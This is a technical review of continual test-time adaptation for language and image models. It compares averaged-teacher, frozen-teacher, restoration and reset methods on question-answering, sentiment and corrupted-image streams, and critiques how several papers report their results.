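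The gradual method needed both hard labels and regularisation (here dropout and batch normalisation, which discourage overfitting). In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, it scored 84% with both, 44% with soft labels and 46% without regularisation. According to the theory, soft labels did poorly because of the zero gradient described earlier.

Gradual self-training does not help with every gradual shift. Kumar and colleagues also built a series in which the share of strongly rotated digits rose in steps of 5%, with no intermediate angles. Gradual self-training scored 33.5% on it, about the same as direct self-training. In text, a stream with steadily more typing errors resembles the gradual rotation. A stream in which Spanish questions slowly replace English ones resembles the mixture, because the first Spanish question is as far from English as the last.

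The theory also doesn't include a slow teacher, since each new model takes over all the labelling before the next shift. An averaged teacher labels today's inputs with weights that partly reflect much older ones. Suppose the inputs move by a hundredth of the margin with each batch and the student keeps up. A teacher that trails by 99 batches is then just within the margin, while one that trails by 999 is about ten margins behind. The comparison is loose, because the lag concerns weights and the margin concerns inputs, but it shows how a slow teacher can turn a series of small shifts into a large one. Döbler and colleagues point out that a faster teacher, the obvious remedy, would be less able to stabilise the student.

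## Does the method work on streams of text?

Self-training usually raises a question-answering model's score by a few points when the inputs shift once and then stay the same. If the inputs keep shifting, the results range from small gains to large drops. In the most varied test so far, the model adapted with the plain teacher-student loop scored almost 14 points below the unadapted model.

### One shift at a time

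Ye and colleagues tested their method, OIL, on ColdQA, a benchmark they assembled from existing question-answering collections. The source model is XLM-RoBERTa trained on SQuAD. The test sets contain questions with speech-recognition, typing or translation errors, text in other languages, and English passages from other domains, such as news. They started again from the source model for each test set.

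OIL stands for online imitation learning. In imitation learning, a program called the learner copies an expert's actions. Here the student is the learner, and it copies the choice of its expert, the teacher, about where an answer starts and ends. Ye and colleagues froze the teacher (α = 1) for the SearchQA and TriviaQA test sets and set α to 0.99 for the rest.

The teacher stays near θ0 mainly because the learning rate is only 0.000001, not because α is 0.99. On the smaller test sets, OIL trains on each batch about five times, so 1,190 questions in batches of eight give about 750 updates. With an α of 0.99, that many updates halve θ0's weight in the teacher's moving average about 11 times.

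OIL's loss replaces p with p + (p − q), a correction that comes from causal inference. Ye and colleagues assume that a question affects the student's answer both directly and through the teacher's bias. Adding the gap p − q during training is meant to leave only the direct effect in p, so OIL uses p alone to answer. But the gap could just as well come from the student's own mistakes.

The table gives average exact match on ColdQA. xTune, a training method used before release, makes the source model's predictions more consistent when the text is altered.

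| Source model | Unadapted | Hard pseudo-labels, no teacher | OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.11 | 56.45 | 57.06 |
| Base with xTune | 58.54 | 58.86 | 59.63 |
| Large | 58.58 | 61.80 | 62.04 |
| Large with xTune | 61.51 | 63.73 | 64.57 |

OIL improved all four models, by between 1.1 and 3.5 points. But on three of them, training the model on its own hard labels gave about 70% or more of that gain, so on a fixed shift the teacher adds fairly little. The teacher did make larger steps safe. On the test sets from other domains, Ye and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for the methods without a teacher, because OIL's rate gave bad results with them.

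On SearchQA, whose passages come from a search engine, OIL's frozen teacher limited gains as well as losses. The large model scored 29.56 without adaptation, 41.26 after training on its own labels, and only 32.54 with OIL. The xTune version scored 32.92 without adaptation, 18.33 after training on its own labels, and 33.74 with OIL. Without true labels, a developer could not have known that training on a model's own labels would help the first model and hurt the second.

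Part of OIL's gain seems to come from marking more accurately where answers start and end. Ye and colleagues report that on the base model, OIL raised exact match by 1.95 points and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, by 1.17. Replacing a completely wrong answer with the right one raises both scores equally, whereas correcting "in March 1911" to "March 1911" raises exact match much more than F1.

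These results also depend on settings that varied between test sets, including a filter that skips a pseudo-label when the student assigns it too low a probability. Ye and colleagues say they did not search for the best settings, but they left the filter off where that worked well and turned it on elsewhere, a choice that seems to require labels. For the large model on natural speech-recognition errors, exact match was 62.10 with the filter and 47.98 without it.

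### Earlier tests with changing inputs

Ye and colleagues ran one continual test on text before CTTA-T. Using MLQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset, they adapted the xTune version of the base model to one language after another, from Spanish to Hindi, without resetting it. With α at 0.999, OIL beat the unadapted model on nearly every language. Training on the model's own labels often did worse than no adaptation, especially towards the end of the sequence.

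Adaptation can make almost every answer wrong. In *Beware of Model Collapse!*, Su, Ji and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the uneven distribution of labels in question answering, where some answer positions are much more common than others. Their method, Anti-CF, uses the source model's predictions to restrain the adapting model. It also relies on a side network that needs a warm-up on source data, which many developers won't have when they adapt the model.

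In *STAF*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a different task, classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. STAF uses a single model, with no averaged teacher. For each comment, the model makes one ordinary prediction and five more with increasing amounts of dropout, and training reduces the differences between them. STAF trains only the settings of the normalisation layers and resets some of them to their source values during training. It also adjusts each answer using stored predictions for similar comments.

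In the main continual test, DistilBERT, a small language model, received ordinary comments, then five kinds of corrupted text, then the ordinary comments again. The unadapted model's average accuracy was 89.82%. STAF raised it by 1.94 points, while Tent lowered it by 0.38. When each kind of text was a separate trial, STAF gained 2.18 points and Tent 2.10, so the gap between them in the continual test came from continuing without a reset.

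Xiong and colleagues also mixed the kinds of text and repeated the sequence eight times. STAF's gain shrank from 2.48 points in the first round to 1.87 in the last. Tent went from a gain of 2.35 points to a loss of 0.98, ending at 88.7%.

That small loss in accuracy may mean that the model has collapsed and now labels every comment harmless. If about 11% of the comments are toxic, such a model would still score about 89%. These comparisons measure only overall accuracy, which can't distinguish a collapsed model from a slightly worse classifier. It also can't show whether STAF catches more toxic comments or only raises fewer false alarms.

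STAF's results support using dropout to create a learning signal, but they provide little evidence about averaged teachers. Xiong and colleagues considered CoTTA's restoration unsuitable for text and left CoTTA out of the comparison.

### The CTTA-T streams

Liu and colleagues put much more varied changes into a single stream. Their short streams have seven tasks: three with artificial errors (speech recognition, typing and translation), three with questions in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, and SearchQA. The long streams have eleven, adding TriviaQA and natural versions of the three kinds of error. For each length, the tasks are arranged in three different orders. If the test sets are the same size as in ColdQA, a long stream contains about 35,500 questions, or 2,200 batches of 16.

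CTTA-T extends the plain loop by varying α with the apparent size of the shift, correcting or discarding doubtful pseudo-labels, and applying restoration to the teacher's weights.

Its strongest competitor in the main comparison is SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023). SAR minimises entropy on the more reliable inputs and looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, so that one bad step does less harm. Looking for such weights raised an image transformer's accuracy on noisy photographs from 35.7% to 47.6%. SAR also resets the model when its loss suggests a collapse.

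The table gives exact match for the base model. Streams 1 to 3 are short and streams 4 to 6 are long.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 52.52 | 52.52 | 52.52 | 55.94 | 55.94 | 55.94 | 54.23 |
| Tent | 28.83 | 29.66 | 38.34 | 36.04 | 19.69 | 8.27 | 26.81 |
| OIL | 39.53 | 36.89 | 46.60 | 37.77 | 43.48 | 28.07 | 38.72 |
| CoTTA | 53.81 | 44.19 | 49.15 | 47.65 | 23.77 | 15.99 | 39.09 |
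| REM | 39.45 | 44.31 | 44.93 | 45.08 | 35.28 | 34.55 | 40.60 |
| SoTTA | 35.23 | 45.43 | 48.83 | 47.37 | 38.15 | 30.25 | 40.88 |
| SAR | 51.80 | 52.13 | 52.52 | 53.08 | 52.77 | 50.36 | 52.11 |
| Anti-CF | 52.83 | 53.35 | 53.23 | 56.47 | 56.22 | 56.18 | 54.71 |
| CTTA-T | 54.14 | 53.88 | 54.07 | 57.74 | 57.63 | 57.71 | 55.86 |

Only CTTA-T and Anti-CF beat the unadapted model on average. SAR came close, perhaps because it often returned to the source weights. Xiong and colleagues suspected the same of SAR in their own test, where it gained only 0.54 points.

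The order of the tasks can matter more than the choice of method. CoTTA scored 47.65, 23.77 and 15.99 on the same eleven tasks in three different orders. The most likely causes are SearchQA and TriviaQA, which are hard and make up about 70% of the questions. Four tasks come after the first of these two sets in stream 4, six in stream 5 and eight in stream 6. A model that collapses on that first set would carry the damage into more tasks in streams 5 and 6 than in stream 4.

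That explanation fits CoTTA's long streams but not all the results. OIL did better on stream 5 than on stream 4. With the xTune model, CoTTA scored 54.80, 55.57 and 56.28 on the three long streams, while Tent ranged from 23.06 on stream 5 to 55.91 on stream 6. The effect of the order depends on the source model, so a good result on one order is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

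The published average also appears to weight each task equally, so SearchQA counts for one-seventh of it. On a real stream, SearchQA would count for far more. The large version of XLM-RoBERTa scores under 30% on SearchQA, so an average weighted by the number of questions would be well below 52.52 on the short streams.

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, ten times the rate Ye and colleagues chose for OIL and a hundred times the rate they chose for Tent on SearchQA and TriviaQA. OIL's loss of 15 points here and its gains on MLQA may therefore reflect the learning rate as well as the variety of the stream. Liu and colleagues also chose two of CTTA-T's thresholds by comparing exact match and F1, which requires labels, but left the older methods at their default settings apart from the learning rate. The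 threshold search probably matters less than the learning rate, because the part of CTTA-T that uses the thresholds contributes little to the final score.

### Which parts of CTTA-T matter

Liu and colleagues added the parts of CTTA-T one at a time and then removed each one from the complete method. The table gives average exact match over the six streams.

| Version | Base | xTune |
|---|---|---|
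| Unadapted | 54.23 | 58.45 |
| Plain teacher-student loop | 40.68 | 46.01 |
| Plus adaptive α | 45.28 | 53.92 |
| Plus cleaner pseudo-labels | 47.63 | 55.72 |
| Plus restoration (complete CTTA-T) | 55.86 | 59.41 |
| Complete, but with α fixed at 0.99 | 55.36 | 59.16 |
| Complete, but without label cleaning | 55.55 | 59.06 |

A slow teacher alone did not keep either model stable. The plain loop lowered the base model's score by 13.55 points and the xTune model's by 12.44. Adapting α and cleaning the pseudo-labels recovered 6.95 points on the base model, which left it 6.60 points below its score without adaptation. The loop did better than no adaptation only when restoration was added.

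Adding adaptive α to the plain loop raises the score by 4.60 points on the base model and 7.91 on the xTune model. In the complete method it matters much less, and replacing it with a fixed 0.99 lowers the scores by only 0.50 and 0.25 points. Removing label cleaning lowers them by 0.31 and 0.35, while removing restoration lowers them by 8.23 and 3.69. Adaptive α and label cleaning probably add little to the complete method because all three parts limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels, and restoration removes most of it without the other two.

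Restoration also helped most on the streams where the loop had failed worst. With the base model, it raised the score from 51.22 to 54.07 on stream 3 (2.85 points) and from 39.46 to 57.71 on stream 6 (18.25 points).

The ablation doesn't test the most useful simple version, the plain loop with only restoration added. If the small losses from removing the other two parts are additive, that version would score about 55.05 on the base model and 58.81 on the xTune model. It would be much simpler than CTTA-T and keep roughly half of its advantage over no adaptation on the base model, and a little over a third on the xTune model.

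Restoration does not guarantee stability, though. CoTTA also restores weights, but in the student, and it still collapsed on the base model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to CoTTA overwriting weights that the student's answers depend on. They did not test CTTA-T with restoration moved to the student, so CoTTA's edited inputs or the learning rate could also have caused the collapse.

CTTA-T improves on the unadapted model by 1.63 points for the base model and 0.96 for the xTune model. The F1 gains are smaller, at 0.91 and 0.71, so some of the improvement again seems to come from answer boundaries. xTune alone, applied before release, raised the unadapted score by 4.22 points, more than twice what CTTA-T added to the base model.

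CTTA-T beat the unadapted model by a small margin on every stream with both source models, and the gain was about the same on long streams as on short ones. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs per stream and report a p-value below 0.01 for each stream, but they do not say which method CTTA-T is being compared with. The six streams also reuse the same questions, so they are not six independent tests.

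### The comparison with large models

Liu and colleagues also tested three large language models zero-shot, meaning without training on the task or examples in the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.03 in exact match, o3 scored 56.39 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.31. CTTA-T averaged 57.64 across the base and xTune models. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that adaptation maintains "substantially higher accuracy" than large models can reach zero-shot.

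The numbers don't support that conclusion. The same average for the two unadapted models is 56.34, already 3.31 points above GPT-4 Turbo and only 0.05 below o3. Adaptation adds 1.30 points, which puts the models 0.33 above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Exact match also favours the small models. Trained on SQuAD, they can answer only by copying a short stretch of the passage. A large model that replies "It opened in March 1911" gets no credit if the reference answer is "March 1911". The comparison includes neither F1, which would have reduced this penalty, nor a few SQuAD examples in the prompt, which would have shown the large models what form the answers should take. Newer models have since replaced all three.

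A small model may still be worth adapting because it takes little compute to run. That argument is separate from accuracy and would require a comparison of compute use.

### Sentiment

Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base, a small language model, to classify English film reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on a stream of reviews and other opinions. The table gives accuracy for the unadapted model and for CTTA-T.

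| Test set | Unadapted | CTTA-T | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 87.64 | 89.95 | 2.31 |
| English | 92.01 | 92.12 | 0.11 |
| Chinese | 58.71 | 59.45 | 0.74 |
| Arabic | 50.63 | 51.06 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 77.05 | 78.38 | 1.33 |
| Japanese | 44.08 | 59.26 | 15.18 |
| Russian | 64.81 | 65.02 | 0.21 |

The published averages are 70.94 and 73.42, but these seven results average 67.85 and 70.75. The published averages for the other methods are also too high. All the published averages would be correct if the table had left out an eighth test set on which every method scored about 92%. The columns for SAR and SoTTA are also swapped in the paper's table of variances between task orders. Neither error changes which method came first.

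Japanese accounts for three quarters of the total gain across the seven sets. Without it, the average gain is 0.86 points. The unadapted model did worse on Japanese than random guessing between two classes would, so it may have been favouring the wrong class. CTTA-T could then have gained many points by shifting predictions towards the other class, without interpreting Japanese any better. Per-class accuracy would show whether this happened, but the published results give only overall accuracy.

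## How does the scheme lose the source model's knowledge?

Over a long stream, the source weights θ0 almost disappear from the teacher's running average. Their direct share after n updates is αⁿ. With α = 0.999, this share is 0.37 after 1,000 updates and 0.007 after 5,000. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* describes this as the teacher losing its anchor to the source model.

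The shrinking share can't be the whole explanation, because the student also started at θ0. All the shares in the average add up to 1, so measuring every student value from θ0 turns the earlier formula for the teacher into

teacher_n = θ0 + (1 − α) Σ αⁿ⁻ⁱ (student_i − θ0)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. The teacher is the source model plus an average of how far the student has moved. If the student never moved, the teacher would still be exactly θ0 after a million updates, even though θ0's direct share would be practically zero. If one of the student's weights sat 0.02 above its source value for 5,000 updates, the teacher's copy of it would end up 0.0199 above.

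Nothing in the plain loop pulls the teacher and student back to θ0. With soft labels and unaltered text, once both have reached θ0 + d, they stay there just as they would at θ0, whether the change helped or did harm. In deployment, wrong pseudo-labels cause many of the updates that move them.

### Forgetting and failing

Useful adaptation moves the weights away from θ0, so this movement alone does not mean the model has lost knowledge. A model forgets its source task if it gets worse at the kind of clean input it learned from. It fails on the current domain if it answers the present inputs less well than the unadapted model would, and either problem can occur without the other.

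Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, ran an image transformer with an averaged teacher through a stream of corrupted photographs and then tested it on clean ones. Its error on the stream was 48.3% with α at 0.99, and 47.5% with α at 0.999 and a tenth of the learning rate. The errors on clean photographs afterwards differed much more, at 25.2% and 17.4% respectively. These are averages of three runs, and the runs with α at 0.99 varied by several points.

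Most long tests measure only the current domain, including those in *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) and *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023). *RDumb* counts a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below the unadapted model's. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation* counts a model as collapsed when it stops predicting some classes that still occur. Amar and Lindenbaum reserve the word for a clean error above 95%.

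All this long-run evidence comes from image classifiers. Press and colleagues' streams last about 117,000 batches, while the longest CTTA-T stream has about 2,200. The plain loop's 13.55-point loss on the CTTA-T streams shows that a language model can collapse even in streams this short, but the image tests are the only evidence of what happens when a loop keeps working past its first few thousand batches.

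### Wrong labels that lead to more wrong labels

The most direct route to loss is error accumulation, and a rising rate of negative flips is a sign of it. A negative flip is an input that the source model got right and the adapted model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse, and the two account for the whole change in accuracy:

adapted accuracy = source accuracy − negative flips + positive flips

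A model whose score stays at 70% may have no flips, or it may have started getting 15% of the inputs wrong and a different 15% right.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* tracked negative flips for four methods with averaged teachers, on streams that repeated the same images 20 times. In most of the experiments, the negative flip rate kept rising. On ImageNet-C, CoTTA's accuracy averaged 52.8% over the 20 passes, the highest in the comparison and far above the unadapted model's 18.0%. Yet its negative flips increased throughout. Accuracy alone can mislead because it hides negative flips when there are more positive ones.

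Measuring the negative flip rate requires true labels, so a deployed system can't do it. The rate also can't exceed the source model's accuracy. If the source model gets 18% of the images right, at most 18% can be negative flips. The rate covers only the images in the stream, so it misses damage to the rest of the source task. Other causes of knowledge loss also produce negative flips, so a rising rate doesn't show which cause is responsible.

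### Drift towards a few favoured answers

The model can also lose knowledge by no longer giving some answers. Amar and Lindenbaum point out that averaging a model's weights does not directly control how often each class serves as a label. Suppose a teacher labels 90% of restaurant reviews positive when only 60% are. Setting α to 0.999 makes this bias slow to change, but the averaging does not move the share back towards 60%. The cross-entropy doesn't correct it either, because it compares the teacher and student one review at a time and has no term for the overall share of each class.

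Hoang and colleagues analyse this drift in a classifier simple enough for exact mathematics. Each input is a single number, drawn from one of two bell-shaped clusters, class 0 or class 1. The classifier stores a centre and a spread for each cluster and assigns each input to the cluster more likely to have produced it. It starts with the true values. After each batch, it moves its stored centre for a class towards the average of the inputs it has just assigned there:

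new centre = α × old centre + (1 − α) × average of the inputs labelled with that class

It updates the spreads in the same way. Hoang and colleagues assume that the true class shares, p0 and p1, stay constant. They then corrupt the labels in one direction by relabelling some correctly identified members of class 1 as class 0.

Let ε_t be the share of the inputs labelled 0 at step t that really belong to class 1. (Hoang and colleagues call this the false-negative rate, a term that usually means the share of class 1 that a classifier labels 0.) Let D be the true distance between the two centres, and d_t the expected distance from the classifier's centre for class 0 to the true centre of class 1. Their main theorem is

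d_t − d_{t−1} ≤ (1 − α) p0 (D − d_{t−1}/(1 − ε_t))

The stored centre for class 0 moves towards class 1 whenever the bracket is negative. This happens when the error share ε_t is greater than 1 − d_{t−1}/D, the fraction of the distance the centre has already covered. If the centre has moved 10% of the way, an error share above 10% moves it further, and one that stays at 10% leaves it where it is.

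So collapse in this model requires the rate of mislabelling to keep rising rather than stay constant. The rate could plausibly rise because, as the centre for class 0 moves, the boundary between the classes moves too, and more members of class 1 fall on the wrong side. When ε_t reaches p1, the classifier labels everything 0, and one wide cluster covers all the data. The theorem assumes that the error rises and does not prove that the loop will make it rise.

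The retention rate α appears only in the factor 1 − α outside the bracket. A slower teacher therefore takes smaller steps towards collapse, but the condition for moving towards collapse is the same for every α below 1.

Hoang and colleagues simulated two clusters centred at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and supplied 6,000 inputs in batches of ten. With α at 0.95 and one in ten correct class-1 labels flipped at each step, the two clusters merged into one. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate, although even the best possible classifier, which it started from, mislabels about 16% of each class because the clusters overlap. Those errors are equally common in both directions, which suggests that whether errors are one-sided matters more than how frequent they are.

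Hoang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real network. They tested RoTTA, which combines an averaged teacher with a memory that holds a balanced number of images from each predicted class. They ran it through the fifteen CIFAR10-C corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class arriving close together. Its error was 24.6% on the first pass, against 43.5% for the unadapted model. Its error rose above the unadapted model's on the seventh pass and reached 70.3% on the twentieth. By then RoTTA was labelling almost every animal a deer and most vehicles aeroplanes. The classes that merged tended to have similar internal features in the source model, so which classes will merge is partly predictable.

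Their own method, PeTTA, measures how far the average features of each class have moved from their source values. As the distance grows, PeTTA raises α and pulls the weights harder towards θ0. A separate loss term keeps the student's predictions close to the source model's. PeTTA's error was 24.3% on the first visit and 23.0% on the twentieth. Without these additions, the average error over the 20 visits was 42.6%. A fixed-strength pull on the weights lowered it only to 42.0%, while the prediction term alone lowered it to 25.4%, and the complete method reached 22.8%. PeTTA needs feature statistics from the source domain, which many developers won't have.

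### Controlling how often each class serves as a label

Amar and Lindenbaum correct the teacher's labels instead of the weights. Their method, SCALAR, keeps the teacher's last 1,024 predictions and rescales them until each class has a chosen share of the total probability, by default an equal share. The student then trains on its usual loss and the loss on these rescaled labels, weighted equally.

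Suppose the window held only two reviews, and the teacher gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being positive. Balancing the two classes to equal shares changes these to about 0.71 and 0.29, so the less certain review is now labelled negative. (SCALAR also sharpens the predictions first, which this example omits.) If both reviews were in fact positive, balancing has created a wrong label, so a window has to be long enough for the chosen shares to be roughly right.

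The main tests used ImageNet-C streams in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images, with a different 50 for each corruption, so the equal shares were far from the true ones. The table gives percentage errors on the stream, then on clean images afterwards. The learning rate also rose twentyfold from the slowest setting to the fastest, so the differences between rows are not due to α alone.

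| Setting | Plain loop, stream | Plain loop, clean | SCALAR, stream | SCALAR, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (α = 0.9) | 86.8 | 76.4 | 48.1 | 21.1 |
| Medium (α = 0.99) | 48.3 | 25.2 | 42.9 | 18.2 |
| Slow (α = 0.999) | 47.5 | 17.4 | 49.1 | 17.3 |

At the fast setting, the plain loop collapsed in two of three runs, while SCALAR stayed stable in all three. At the slow setting, balancing slightly raised the error on the stream. Supplying the true class shares lowered SCALAR's error at the fast setting only from 48.1% to 46.1%, so most of the benefit came from preventing any class from taking over.

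The warning sign for this route is a fall in the effective number of classes, which is the exponential of the entropy of the average pseudo-label. This number is 2 if the teacher uses two classes equally often, and 1.06 if it gives one of them 99% of the probability. Amar and Lindenbaum found that error tended to rise as the number fell. Calculating the number requires no true labels, but it can also be low because the inputs really do come from few classes. In one of their streams, only 50 classes ever appeared. On that stream, EATA, an entropy method without a teacher, ended with an error of 44.2% at a cautious learning rate, and adding SCALAR with equal shares raised the error to 48.7%.

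Equal shares would be a strange target for question answering, where the "classes" are positions in a passage and answers occur at some positions much more often than at others. A version for text would need a reasonable estimate of those frequencies.

### Overwriting and the loss of internal variety

Training on pseudo-labels can make the model lose earlier knowledge even when the labels are correct. For example, gradient steps on Spanish questions change weights that the model also uses for Chinese ones. The loss covers only the current batch, so it does not measure any loss of accuracy on Chinese. When this overwriting happens, the score on an earlier domain or on clean source inputs falls while the score on the current domain does not.

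Amar and Lindenbaum ran a side experiment with α at 0.999 throughout the network. Adaptation cut the average error on the fifteen CIFAR100-C corruptions from 35.4% to 27.1%, but raised the error on clean images from about 17.3% to 25.3%. SCALAR was balancing the labels in this run, so a takeover by a few classes is an unlikely cause of the forgetting, but wrong labels are a possible one. To test whether wrong labels are responsible, an experimenter could train the student on true labels for the later domains and then retest the earlier ones. Forgetting was not inevitable, since the same experiment with α at 0.9999 ended with a clean error of 15.9%.

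The student's internal representations can also become less varied, because the loss only measures how well the student matches the teacher's final answer. A sentiment classifier, for example, could come to represent all favourable reviews in nearly the same way, no longer distinguishing praise for the food from praise for the service. Its current answers might be just as accurate, but it would have fewer distinctions to draw on when the inputs changed.

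Effective rank measures this variety. The experimenter runs a fixed set of inputs through the network, puts their internal features into a matrix, and computes its singular values, which give the matrix's strength along each independent direction. Dividing each one by their sum gives shares p_i, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

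*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* computed the effective rank of 150 images after every 50 batches in six cases where a method with an averaged teacher had collapsed at a batch size of 64. The effective rank fell by roughly half in four cases and only slightly in the other two, so a steady effective rank doesn't rule out collapse. The measurements also can't show whether the loss of variety caused the falling accuracy or merely accompanied it.

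### Many small steps

Some losses are too gradual to notice at any one step. If each batch lowers accuracy by a thousandth of a point, 100 batches lower it by a tenth of a point, which is well within the ordinary variation between batches, but 20,000 lower it by 20 points. The experimenter can see this decline only by comparing results on the same kind of input from far apart in the stream.

The loss of knowledge can also speed up. Hoang and colleagues ran TRIBE through ImageNet-C 20 times. TRIBE adds the source model to the teacher and student as a third network. Its error rose from 63.6% on the first pass to 79.8% on the tenth, never by more than about three points between passes, and was still below the unadapted model's 82.0%. A ten-pass test would have missed the collapse that followed, when error reached 96.5% on the twelfth pass and 99.8% by the fourteenth.

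A loop with an averaged teacher and no other safeguards loses accuracy sooner. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* used CoTTA's loss without its restoration step. The student averaged 27.3% accuracy over one pass through ImageNet-C, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model, but 7.9% over 20 passes. The complete versions of four averaged-teacher methods were also each tested on five long streams at two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 cases, they scored at least a point below the unadapted model.

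Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to expose this kind of slow decline. It applies two corruptions to every photograph. One gradually fades as the other grows, and then a new corruption starts to replace the second. Each run contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual ImageNet-C sequence. They measured an unadapted network's accuracy on each mixture in advance and chose mixtures that kept it nearly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2%. A fall in an adapted model's accuracy therefore comes from the adaptation, not from harder images.

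The table gives their average accuracies on the usual sequence and on the three levels of CCC. Only RPL and CoTTA use a teacher and a student. ETA minimises entropy on selected images, and EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from θ0.

| Method | Usual sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Fresh normalisation statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
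| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA nearly doubled the unadapted model's accuracy on the usual sequence but was less accurate than that model on every level of CCC. EATA is ETA with a penalty that keeps the weights close to θ0, so comparing the two shows the penalty's effect. The penalty lowered accuracy by two points on the usual sequence but raised it from 1.1% to 35.4% on CCC-Medium.

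RDumb is Press and colleagues' deliberately crude alternative. It uses ETA's loss and resets all the student's weights to θ0 after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It had the highest accuracy in every column. Resetting loses little accuracy here because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 batches. The interval hardly mattered above 500 batches, though resetting every 125 batches lowered accuracy by over four points.

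Resets also worked better than the penalty on an image transformer, which scored 42.0% on CCC-Medium unadapted, 38.5% with EATA's penalty and 50.2% with RDumb's resets. But resets don't always prevent harm, because a thousand batches of adaptation can be enough to make a model worse. On CCC-Hard, another transformer scored 9.3% unadapted and 8.0% with RDumb.

Whether PeTTA improves on resetting is unclear. Hoang and colleagues report errors on CCC of 64% for PeTTA and 75% for RDumb. But they describe resetting RDumb after every 1,000 images, not every 1,000 batches, and Press and colleagues' own figure for RDumb on CCC-Medium corresponds to an error of 61%. When *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* tested both methods on CCC-Medium, RDumb reached 37.0% accuracy and PeTTA 13.4%, below the unadapted model's 16.8%. These runs differ in their settings, so they don't prove that resetting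 is better, but the independent test did not reproduce PeTTA's advantage.

A language model would probably lose more performance at each reset than RDumb's image network does. Right after a reset, the image network still has fresh normalisation statistics, which are enough for 27.9% accuracy on CCC-Medium, while most language models would fall back to their unadapted score.

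## How can the teacher be kept tied to the source model?

The most direct way to keep the teacher tied to the source model is to never update it. With α = 1, the teacher's weights stay at θ0 for the whole stream, so the source model labels every batch and the student's mistakes don't affect the labels.

### A frozen teacher

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* compares frozen and moving teachers in loops with no other safeguards, using two losses. The consistency loss is CoTTA's cross-entropy, where the teacher receives altered images. The contrastive loss, from another teacher-student method called AdaContrast, pulls together the internal features of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. The moving teachers had an α of 0.999. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent.

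| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency, moving | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, moving | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

On a single pass, freezing the teacher made little difference. On the longer streams, the students with moving teachers fell below the unadapted model in three of four cases, while those with frozen teachers stayed well above it.

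Some of that accuracy comes from refreshing the normalisation statistics, which both copies still do because freezing applies only to the trained weights. In the same study's runs with batches of 64, refreshing the statistics without any training gave accuracies of 31.4%, 31.4% and 27.3% on these three streams. The consistency loss with a frozen teacher therefore seems to have kept that gain without adding to it. The contrastive loss added between 4 and 5.5 points.

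### How a student can surpass its frozen teacher

A student can become more accurate than the labels it learns from, so it need not just copy the source model. Suppose ten restaurant reviews praise the service in similar words, and the teacher labels seven correctly but gets three wrong because of accidents of wording. Those three errors give the student no common pattern to learn. The shared wording appears in all ten reviews, most of which are labelled "positive", so the student may come to label all ten correctly. If the teacher had labelled seven of the ten wrongly, the same process could make the student wrong on all ten.

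In the long tests, students had higher average accuracy than their frozen teachers in all but two combinations of method and dataset, and in every combination when the experimenters chose the learning rate using true labels. A moving teacher stays close to its student, so its labels reflect the student's improvements as well as its mistakes. A frozen teacher's labels reflect neither, and the student stops improving once it has learned what it can from those fixed labels.

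Even so, those labels are safer than the student's own. The experimenters removed the teacher from CoTTA and again used true labels to choose the learning rate, this time on a single pass. The student then averaged 26.7% on four long streams, 23.1 points lower than with a frozen teacher.

With a frozen teacher, the rate of negative flips, averaged over four methods, also no longer showed an upward trend on any benchmark. This partly follows from freezing the teacher, because a student that reproduced the source model's answers exactly would have no flips, negative or positive.

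### What freezing costs

The four methods were AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL, a variant of CoTTA. They scored at least a point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 long tests. Freezing their teachers reduced this to three tests, all of which used batches of ten. The table gives average accuracy over the five long streams.

| Method | Batches of 64, moving | Batches of 64, frozen | Batches of 10, moving | Batches of 10, frozen |
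|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 38.2 | 50.4 | 26.0 | 48.8 |
| CoTTA | 42.7 | 45.1 | 16.9 | 42.1 |
| RoTTA | 38.1 | 46.1 | 39.3 | 46.7 |
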